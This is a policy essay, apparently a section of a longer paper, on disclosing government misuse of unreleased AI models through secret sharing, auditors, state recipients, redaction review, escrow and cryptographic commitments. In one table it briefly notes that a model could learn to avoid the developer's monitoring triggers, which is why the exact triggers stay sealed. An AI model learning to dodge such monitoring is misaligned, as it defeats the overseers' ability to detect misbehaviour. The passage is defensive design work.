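4. Two recipients who want to open the report compare their points. Suppose they have the heights after one step and three steps, 10 and 16. The line rose by 6 in two steps, so it rises by 3 per step, and going back one step from 10 gives the key, 7.

A recipient who knows only that the line passes through 10 after one step can't work out where it started, because a line from any starting height could pass through that point. Shamir's actual method does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so a recipient with only one point learns nothing about the key. To require three recipients instead of two, the developer would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

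The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the report is true. A developer could seal a false report, or hand out points that don't lie on one line, although later versions of the method let recipients check their points. The risk of a leak rises again once two recipients have opened the report. Any two captured recipients can also open it, and with four independent recipients there is a 35% chance that at least two are captured, so the engineer is no safer than with a single recipient.

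In practice, recipients who can't read a report don't know whether it is worth opening, so somebody has to prompt them. The engineer could tell them which month's report to open, or an auditor who had read the original could recommend opening it. Without a prompt, the reports might sit unread for years. In an emergency, the recipients might also lose hours finding each other. Threshold release therefore seems better suited to detailed evidence, such as full usage logs, than to the first warning that something is wrong.

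An independent recipient must also be able to understand the report and willing to act on it. If only half of the uncaptured recipients meet both conditions, the chance that at least one of four independent recipients acts is 82%, compared with 35% for a single recipient. The chance that at least two act, as threshold release requires, is only 44%. A few recipients who know the subject and will keep pursuing the matter may be more useful than a long list of recipients who are unlikely to act.

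### States and allies

In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that people outside the federal government already check some of its secret work. She starts with those usually listed as watching government secrets on the public's behalf (congressional committees, courts, and leakers and whistleblowers) and, like Sagar, finds them all weak.

She adds technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies. The executive needs their help with national security. Companies run the systems that foreign hackers attack, local officials run elections, and allies collect their own intelligence. Through this work they learn some of what the government is doing and know enough to question it. Unlike leakers, they can object without revealing secrets. For example, the first Trump administration spent more than a year trying to persuade allies to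 keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, and several governments pushed back. Britain was one of them, but it reversed its decision in July 2020 after new US sanctions on Huawei, so an ally's resistance may not last.

Deeks concedes that these checks work only while the executive needs the outsiders' cooperation. In the invented case, the office needs the developer to run the model, so the developer can ask awkward questions or cut off the office's access. The developer would lose this influence if the office ran its own copy on government computers. A disclosure law could keep states and allies informed even when the executive didn't need them, but they would know about the abuse without having any cooperation to withhold.

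State agencies are probably the most practical outside recipients in the United States, since California already has a secure portal for AI reports. The President can't dismiss their staff, but he can threaten their states' funding. In December 2025 he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States generally can't force a federal agency to hand over its files. If California received the engineer's finding, it could question the developer and alert members of Congress, but would have trouble investigating the office.

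California and New York both have Democratic governors, who would be more eager to expose a Republican president than one of their own. Sending reports to a Republican state as well would help, and Utah may become a candidate. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator there, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. It would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

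The EU AI Office is even further from the President's reach and can question a developer that sells in Europe. But its confidentiality duties would make it hard to warn Americans. It is also part of the European Commission, which negotiates with Washington over trade and might not want a quarrel about a domestic American scandal. The Office would be less independent if the suspect were a European government, because national governments nominate the commissioners.

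Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical expertise than most possible recipients, and it regularly publishes its work. But its access to models depends largely on developers' goodwill, and it answers to a British minister. British intelligence also works closely with the NSA, and took part in some of the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, so a British government might be reluctant to embarrass an American security agency. The institute would be a good recipient for evidence that a company had built a secretly loyal model, but a less reliable one for the office's list of names.

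### Auditors and embedded evaluators

States and allies mostly have to trust the developer's account, while an auditor could inspect the logs. The value of that inspection depends on who pays the auditor, who grants it access, and who can dismiss it.

SB 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that California enacted in September 2026, lets auditors apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set up the process. A company may pay the organisation that assesses it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from buying a good result directly, but the company can still hire a more lenient organisation next time.

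SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have some incentive to be audited, because a court may consider an audit as evidence if somebody later sues over harm from the company's AI. But SB 813 gives auditors no right of access, so a developer with something to hide can decline the audit or keep the auditor away from its government accounts.

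The agency can end an organisation's designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and doubts about its integrity. The agency answers to the Governor, so the President can't use this power to punish an auditor. Each organisation must report its methods and funding to the agency and the Legislature every year, but the law doesn't require it to tell either of them what its audits found.

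The other law, AB 1405, requires the agency to create a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans this only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. This seems a serious weakness, because an auditor who hopes to be hired by the company soon afterward has a reason to be lenient.

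AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. In the invented case, sending the report to the developer would be useful if a few managers had hidden the office's work from the board, but not if the board already knew about it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, has a similar problem. It is a single page of voluntary promises, and the President described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the auditor answers to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company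 fixes any problems.

An independent committee is a better recipient than a chief executive who is under suspicion. But the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The accord singles out cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into systems on their own. An auditor could confirm that the controls against all of these risks worked and never ask what a government customer was doing.

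The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the federal draft from June 2026, would be much stricter about access. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

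| Arrangement | Who pays the auditor? | Who grants access? | Who could remove the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Usually the company | The company | The company, by not rehiring it, or a California agency |
| White House accord | Probably the company | The company | Probably the company |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | The company | The law | The company, by not rehiring it, or federal officials who control licences |

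None of these arrangements would be safe if the company and the executive colluded. A better arrangement might fund auditors through a levy on all developers, let someone other than the company choose them, and give them a legal right to see customer records. The auditor would then send any evidence of political misuse to every recipient on the same day. This would cost more and the companies would dislike it, but an auditor who can report only to its client can't act as an independent check.

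An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer for weeks or months. She might notice things that never appear in an audit file, such as a government account that nobody on the monitoring team will discuss. METR's three-week exercise inside a company was a short version of this, but its secrecy rule would endanger an evaluator who happened to find the office's queries.

The developer can also end an evaluator's access. As a partial remedy, the evaluator could send every recipient a short monthly statement saying whether she still had full access. If the statements stopped, the recipients would know to ask why, even if she wasn't free to tell them.

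### Foreign recipients and the risk of espionage

An engineer who sends the British government evidence about an American security agency will look disloyal and may be committing a crime, because the Espionage Act covers passing national defence information to foreign governments, even friendly ones. The office could then spend months talking about the foreign recipient instead of the list of names.

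Sending reports to an ally also carries a security risk, because the ally's staff may include spies whom the United States had no chance to screen. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain cooperated on the atomic bomb, as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. But Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists Britain sent to the Manhattan Project, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

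Secret sharing helps with this objection. If a British agency held one point on Shamir's line, it couldn't read anything alone, and neither could a spy who stole the point. The rules could also require at least one American among the recipients who open a report, so that two foreign governments couldn't open it together. But a developer probably couldn't legally send classified material abroad, even encrypted, so allies are more promising recipients for a company's unclassified reports on its own models than for evidence about secret government work.

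### When everyone waits for someone else

Four recipients may do less than one if each assumes that another will act. An official who speaks up might lose funding, access or friends in Washington, so she would prefer that somebody else do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

Adding honest recipients can make it more likely that nobody acts. Suppose the recipients can't talk to each other, and acting would harm each of them a fifth as much as nobody acting would. A lone recipient would act, since staying silent would harm her five times as much. With several recipients, the standard solution in game theory has each stay silent just often enough that the others do equally well by acting or staying silent. With two recipients, each stays silent 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With four, each stays silent about 58% of the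 time, and there is a 12% chance that nobody acts. These numbers are invented too, and real officials don't randomise like this.

This is a reason to assign responsibility among the recipients rather than go back to a single recipient who might be captured. A law could name one recipient to respond first and another to take over if the first has done nothing after, say, 14 days. It could also require each recipient to tell the others in writing whether they think the report needs action. The recipients would then know who was waiting, and an official who had written "no action needed" under the engineer's finding would have to defend that judgment later.

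### Federal pre-emption

State agencies can receive these reports only while state law can require developers to send them. Congress can override (pre-empt) state law, and the White House has asked it to. The White House's March 2026 framework says that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but none of these would obviously require a developer to report on its internal models.

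By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 the President signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the President nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

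The pressure may have an effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any judge had decided the cases. The centre says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements.

The main bill in Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Because this covers only "new" obligations, it might not affect California's existing reports, but it would probably stop California from adding political misuse to its list of reportable incidents. In November, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, floor pre-emption, in which federal law would override only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico,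 write that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

The incoming Democratic majorities make a broad ban on state laws much less likely. But they fall short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Congress may therefore pass neither version soon, which would leave the states as recipients by default.

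Industry argues for a national standard partly because of cost. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on December 1 that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Security is another argument for a national standard. If all 50 states demanded the same confidential report, and each had a 2% chance of leaking it, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%.

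Both arguments support limiting the number of recipients and giving developers one form, but they don't require the federal government to be the only recipient. Congress could write a single national reporting form and have developers send it to a federal agency, congressional committees and two or three states led by different parties.

Floor pre-emption could still cause trouble for this design, because somebody has to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state that required developers to send each report to an additional independent recipient would say this protects people against a captured federal agency. A developer could answer that an extra copy makes a leak more likely, and so makes the public less safe. Unless Congress says in the bill that adding an independent recipient counts as protection, judges will have to choose between these arguments.

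## Publishing part of a report, or publishing it later

A sealed report held by four independent recipients is hidden from the public, though most of it may not need sealing. A developer could publish the harmless parts at once, publish others when they are no longer sensitive, and seal only the rest. It could also tell the public that the sealed part exists.

### Secrets people know about

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) applies the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's 1988 distinction between shallow and deep secrets to governments. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if people know that an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if nobody outside the agency suspects that they exist. Most secrets are somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

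In the invented case, the office's work starts as a deep secret. The politicians on the office's list don't know it has the model, so they can't ask what it is doing with the model. Pozen points out that FOIA requests and lawsuits help only people who already know roughly what to look for, and may even push officials towards deeper secrecy.

If the developer published only the sentence "A government customer may be misusing one of our unreleased models," the secret would become shallow, meaning the public would know it existed but not its details. The sentence names nobody and would be of little use to a foreign spy, but journalists could ask every agency whether it was the customer, and a committee could subpoena the developer.

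Pozen recommends requiring governments to make this kind of disclosure. Officials would publish the types of action they take, their reasons and the legal powers they rely on, while keeping particular targets and sources secret. They would also disclose how they interpret the law, since a president's view of what the law allows him to do is a good guide to how he will act. If the office's lawyers had decided that ranking politicians was ordinary law enforcement, that opinion would be worth publishing even without the list.

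In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson made a similar demand, for "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Even when citizens can't see a secret, they should be able to see and argue about the rules for keeping it. Mokrosinska argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that people will always disagree about what they need to know, so legislation has to settle it. A law that gives people a right to some information therefore also makes it legitimate to withhold the rest. If she is right, secrecy under a public statute has a democratic basis that secrecy under an unpublished framework lacks.

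Some people also defend deep secrets. The Blog of the APA (2026) discusses Gabriel Schoenfeld's defence of the Manhattan Project, in which he argues that a democracy's survival can outweigh its citizens' right to hold the government to account. The blog calls this trade-off problematic. His argument also fits AI poorly, because people already assume that frontier developers have unreleased models and that governments want them.

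Pozen finds deep secrecy less objectionable when there is a crisis, officials have clear legal authority and a narrow, uncontroversial aim, disclosure would do severe harm, and officials admit what they did as soon as possible. The office would have trouble meeting most of these conditions.

### Public rules for secret tests

The government could apply the same idea to the model reviews under Executive Order 14409. De Mooy wants it to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves classified, as it does with export controls. The easiest threshold to publish would be the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. But a developer could stay just below the threshold, or add dangerous abilities later with extra training that takes little computing power. She would use this threshold only to decide which models to look at,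 and rely on capability tests to decide which are dangerous.

She would also set a maximum length for each review. When time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Every review would end in approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It would announce any restriction promptly. Classification would protect technical findings, but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

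None of this would reveal to a foreign government which attacks the NSA can detect. It also wouldn't show Americans what officials do with a model while they have it. To show that, the government would have to publish its rules of use, such as "officials may use the model only for testing", and the number of exceptions it had made. Officials could secretly break such a rule. But Pozen says of reporting duties in general that an official who ignores one becomes a lawbreaker, which makes secrecy riskier for him.

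### A worked example

Charnock and colleagues list fifteen questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally, but for now they mostly let developers decide which answers are too sensitive to publish.

Suppose the developer in the invented case files such a report on 1 March. It publishes some answers that day and others on 1 September. It seals the rest and sends them on 1 March to a federal agency, a state regulator, congressional committee members from both parties, and an auditor. The table shows one reasonable way to sort the answers, with a sixteenth question added at the end.

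| Question | When and where the answer goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How is the internal model related to released ones? | Published in September | It may reveal a product before launch |
| How does it score on public tests of AI research skills? | Published in March | Scores don't reveal methods |
| What share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internal models? | Rough figure in September | It reveals strategy and could push competitors to speed up |
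| What can it do that public models can't? | General description in March | People may need to take precautions |
| What kinds of task does it do? | Published in March | Developers already publish similar summaries |
| How long does it work without human steering? | Range in September | It shows how far the developer has automated its research |
| What share of changes to the training process does an expert review, and how? | Published in March | This reveals no code |
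| What safeguards are in place? | Outline in March, details sealed | Details help attackers |
| How has the developer tested its safeguards? | Methods in March, weaknesses sealed until fixed | Unfixed weaknesses help attackers |
| How does it score on tests for misbehaviour and ease of monitoring? | Published in March | A score doesn't explain how to fool a monitor |
| Which uses are banned? | Published in March | Outsiders can then recognise a violation |
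| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | Published in March | They work better if people know about them |
| What behaviour does the developer watch for, and how will it respond? | Outline in March, exact triggers sealed | An insider, or the model, could learn to avoid the triggers |
| How often does the developer review its practices? | Published in March | There is little to protect |
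| Who has access? | Number and seniority in March, names sealed | Spies could target named employees |
| Which outside customers have early access, and for what? | Number and type in March, names, purposes and logs sealed | The public learns that there is something to ask about |

Charnock and colleagues also suggest showing the answer about related models to auditors and regulators first and publishing it later. They would tell only trusted third parties how much autonomy the models have. But a range such as "several hours" would probably be of little use to a competitor six months later, and it would help the public judge how closely people supervise the work.

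They single out four questions as the most useful relative to the burden each imposes: what the model can do that public models can't, what safeguards it has, what behaviour the developer watches for, and how much of the training process experts review. The developer can answer all four in March, at least in outline.

Only the added question would expose the office, since the other fifteen are about the developer's own use of its models. The public answer might read, "Three government agencies have early access to unreleased models. We have found possible misuse by one of them and sent the details to the recipients listed in the law." The sealed part would name the office and include the engineer's finding.

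That line would also alert the office, which might delete its own files, so the developer should send the logs to the sealed recipients before it publishes anything. A counter-intelligence agency with a legitimate project might object even to being counted, and if the developer had only one government customer, everyone might guess who it was. Writing "fewer than five" would make the customer harder to identify.

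### Who checks the redactions?

The developer and the government would each have reasons to seal more than necessary, so somebody has to check.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Likely abuse or mistake | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows its own systems best | Calls an embarrassment a trade secret | The passage stays secret |
| A government agency | Knows what foreign spies want | Calls its own misconduct a security matter | The passage stays secret |
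| An independent reviewer with a deadline | Has less to hide | Misjudges a technical danger | The passage becomes public |

SB 53 lets companies decide. This would work in the invented case, where the developer wants the finding made public, but not if the developer were the abuser or colluding with the government.

In the invented case, a government agency would be the worst choice to decide what gets published. If officials could veto parts of the March report, they would probably first delete the sentence about possible misuse. Although the developer would have sent its report to several independent bodies, the government suspected of misuse would still control what the public learned.

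In April 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to publish a summary of its report on how the CIA had treated terrorism suspects. The White House put the CIA in charge of proposing redactions. In August the committee got back a version with about 15% of the text blacked out, and its chair, Dianne Feinstein, complained that the redactions hid facts supporting the report's findings. The committee negotiated until December and published the summary only weeks before the Democrats lost control of the Senate. Some of the redactions may well have protected people at risk, but the agency under investigation should not have chosen them.

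An independent reviewer could read the full report and have, say, 14 days to decide which passages to withhold. The company and the government could give her their arguments in writing, and either could appeal to a court. Any passage that she or the court hadn't withheld by the deadline would become public. She might get some technical questions wrong, so she could have one short extension for a specific passage if she needed expert advice.

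The reviewer should also have a copy of the report. In Serbia, a human rights group asked the intelligence agency how many people it had put under electronic surveillance in 2005. The country's independent information commissioner ordered the agency to answer, but it refused, and he could not publish the number himself because he didn't have it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the group in 2013, criticising the agency's "obstinate reluctance", as Mokrosinska recounts.

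Unlike the outsiders that Deeks describes, a reviewer who gets the report directly from the developer can do her job even if the executive doesn't need her cooperation. She would still need an employer that the President can't control. After Trump v. Slaughter, the President could probably control a reviewer inside a federal agency, so a state or a court would be a better employer. An officer of Congress could also do the job, at least for reports that Congress already receives.

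### Automatic release

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has found that courts forget many of their sealed surveillance orders, so "temporary" seals become permanent, according to *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018). To read an old order, a member of the public would have to discover that it existed, confirm that the seal had expired and ask the right courthouse for it.

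Under automatic release, a document becomes public on a fixed date unless somebody extends its secrecy. In 1992 Congress passed a law like this for records on the assassination of President Kennedy. Agencies had to release everything by October 2017 unless the President certified that a specific harm outweighed the public interest. The deadline led to the release of thousands of documents, but President Trump and then President Biden postponed the release of others. The government published most of the rest in March 2025, more than seven years after the deadline.

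The weakness was that the head of the executive could renew the seal. For the report in the example, an independent body could have that power instead. The sealed part would open after two years unless the body voted to keep particular passages secret for one more year. It would have to announce each renewal and state what kind of information was involved and how many times it had renewed that seal before, so the public would still know that something was being withheld.

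Automatic release also gives a president less reason to sabotage the body. Leaving seats empty can stop a commission from opening an investigation, but here it would lead to the documents being released. He might still do it to harm a company whose trade secrets were in the file, so a court should be able to extend the seal on those secrets if the body can't meet. Since any deadline can pass by accident, developers should leave out anything that would always be dangerous to publish, such as model weights.

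In theory, a document could be sealed until later without relying on anyone to release it. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest sealed a message inside a mathematical puzzle that he expected to take 35 years of continuous computing. A Belgian programmer solved it in 2019, after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Nobody could have stopped him, but the method can't reliably set a release date, so it is more practical to have a court clerk release the document on a scheduled date.

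### Information escrow

The engineer may hesitate to report the office because he thinks he is the only witness. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution to this problem, using sexual harassment as a main example. A victim gives a sealed complaint to an escrow agent, who forwards it only if somebody else files a complaint about the same person, so nobody has to come forward first. Callisto, an American non-profit, later built a similar system for students.

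In escrow, a report is released when another sender files a matching one, rather than when the recipients vote to release it, as in threshold release. Engineers at several AI developers could each deposit a report of what they had seen a government office do. If two of them named the same office, the escrow agent would send both reports to the legislative committee and the other recipients.

An example with invented numbers shows when escrow helps. Suppose four engineers at different companies have noticed the office's work. Each has a 10% chance of speaking out alone, but a 50% chance of making a sealed deposit, because it feels safer. Without escrow, the chance that at least one speaks out is about 34%. With escrow, the chance that at least two make deposits is about 69%.

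If there is only one witness, however, the escrow never releases the report. This may be the usual situation, since an office with something to hide would have little reason to use several developers. The engineer in the invented case might feel that he had done his duty by depositing his report, and never go to anyone who could act. An escrow should therefore let him set a date after which his report is released even without a match.

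The escrow agent must also recognise when two reports are about the same office, even though one engineer may know it by its official name and another only by an account number. If the office suspected that someone had deposited a report, it could file a fake one about itself to trigger a match and try to learn who wrote the other. The agent could reduce that risk by verifying where people work and by sending matched reports only to recipients outside the executive.

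### Proving that nobody changed the report

A company that seals a report for two years could rewrite its own copy during that time. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

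1. The developer adds a long random number to the sealed part of its March report.
2. It runs the result through the hash function.
3. It publishes the 64 characters on 1 March.
4. When the seal ends, it releases the sealed part and the random number.
5. Anyone can run the same calculation and compare the result with the published code.

If the developer had meanwhile changed "ranks politicians by legal exposure" to "document analysis", the codes wouldn't match. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected the sealed part was only an agency's name could try every agency until one gave the right code.

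The method resembles Senator Rockefeller's keeping a sealed copy of his letter about warrantless wiretapping, except that outsiders don't have to trust whoever holds the copy. But a developer could publish codes for two versions of a report and later release the more convenient one. To prevent this, the law should require one numbered code per report, on a public list where a gap would be obvious. The developer could also claim to have lost the file, so the recipients of the sealed report need their own copies. The code would prove only that the report hadn't changed, so it wouldn't reveal whether the March report was false when the developer wrote it.

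### The 2018 system for surveillance orders

Frankle and his co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used commitments in a larger system meant to show that secret surveillance followed the rules. They designed it for court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. In 2016, US law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal such orders and forbid the companies from telling the users.

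Judge Smith had proposed that each order carry a public cover sheet listing facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues wanted to reveal less about each case while proving more about the system. Under their proposal, everyone involved would post to a public ledger that people can add to but never edit.

1. A judge approves an order, and posts a commitment to it with the date when the seal ends.
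2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company sends the data. It posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
4. When the seal ends, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the commitment.

The proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and you would have less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The 2018 system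 does something similar with more advanced mathematics and only one message. An agency can prove that the email address in its request is the one in the judge's order without revealing the address. It can also hide which order it relied on, by proving that the request matches one of last month's orders.

The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor whom police arrested in 2016 for spying on a love interest. The prosecutor had forged judges' signatures for about a year. This system would have made the forgery harder to hide, because the prosecutor's requests would have needed public proof that they matched judges' orders, and no judge had issued those orders.

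The system also calculates statistics without collecting the underlying figures in one place. Suppose one judge has approved 7 orders and another has approved 4. The first judge splits her 7 into three numbers that add up to it, say 10, −5 and 2, and sends one to each of three courts. The second splits his 4 into −3, 6 and 1 and does the same. Each court adds the two numbers it received, and the results are 7, 1 and 3. These add up to 11, the correct total, but no court has learned either judge's figure. The actual design uses the twelve regional federal appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one court's server is secure.

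Frankle and colleagues tested the statistics with random data on one computer that simulated every participant. When all the judges took part equally, adding up figures from 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. When twelve courts did the computation, adding up figures from 1,000 judges, about the size of the federal judiciary, took under 20 seconds, not counting the time to send the numbers. Harder calculations, such as counting how many judges had approved more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. That is fast enough for figures published once or twice a year. In 2018 the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

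AI developers could use the same methods. Every quarter, each could post a cryptographic commitment to its list of government customers, and together they could calculate how many of those customers were using models without the usual restrictions. SB 53's anonymised summaries may have to be vague because there are so few large developers. The joint total could be exact, because even the body publishing it wouldn't know each company's figure.

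The proofs can't show that an entry describes what really happened, and Frankle and colleagues say that no technology can force people to record events correctly. If an agency posts one request and sends the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. If a company posts a false answer, the agency can report it. But if the two collude, they can post nothing, or post false entries that agree with each other, and every proof will still be valid.

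For that situation, the researchers rely on trials. When prosecutors use the data as evidence, the judge should ask whether the proper entries are on the ledger. This is reasonable for ordinary police work, but the office's list would probably never come before a judge, because prosecutors could charge a politician with a real but minor offence and never mention how they had chosen him.

The system also depends on courts posting their orders honestly. The office in the hypothetical case has no court order, so unless Congress required it to get one, there would be no first entry for the others to match.

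In an earlier paper, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park considered how to use similar proofs when the law itself is secret, as with some rulings on intelligence surveillance. An agency could prove that it had followed a rule nobody outside could read. This would catch an official who broke the rule, but would not help if the rule allowed the office to rank politicians. Thompson's demand for public rules therefore has to be met first.

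### Delay

Suppose the office starts work six weeks before an election, and the engineer notices on the tenth day.

| What the public could learn | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|
| Possible misuse by a government customer, if the law requires notice within three days | Day 13 |
| The same line, in a quarterly report | Up to day 90 |
| Passages that the reviewer clears after a quarterly report | Up to day 104 |
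| How far the developer has automated its research | About six months after the report |
| Annual statistics | Up to a year later, or more |
| The office's name and the logs, if the seal isn't renewed | Two years after the report |

The election is on day 42, so only the three-day notice is certain to arrive before it. A commitment posted on the first day would help a historian, but voters couldn't learn anything from its 64 characters.

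Late publication can still deter people. An official who expects to be looking for another job in two years may refuse to help if he knows that the logs will be published then. A leader who is trying to keep power for good has less to fear, because if he succeeds, he will still be in power on the release date and can cancel the release. Delayed disclosure is more useful when a government removes the checks on its power slowly, as in the executive coups that worry Davidson, since a report from the first year may come out while some checks remain.

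Lawmakers should set each delay according to what an abuser could do before it ends. Six months seems fine for the share of computing power that a developer uses internally. If a government office may be using a model against its opponents, the recipients should get the office's name and the logs on the day the developer finds out, and the public should hear within three days that the recipients have this information.
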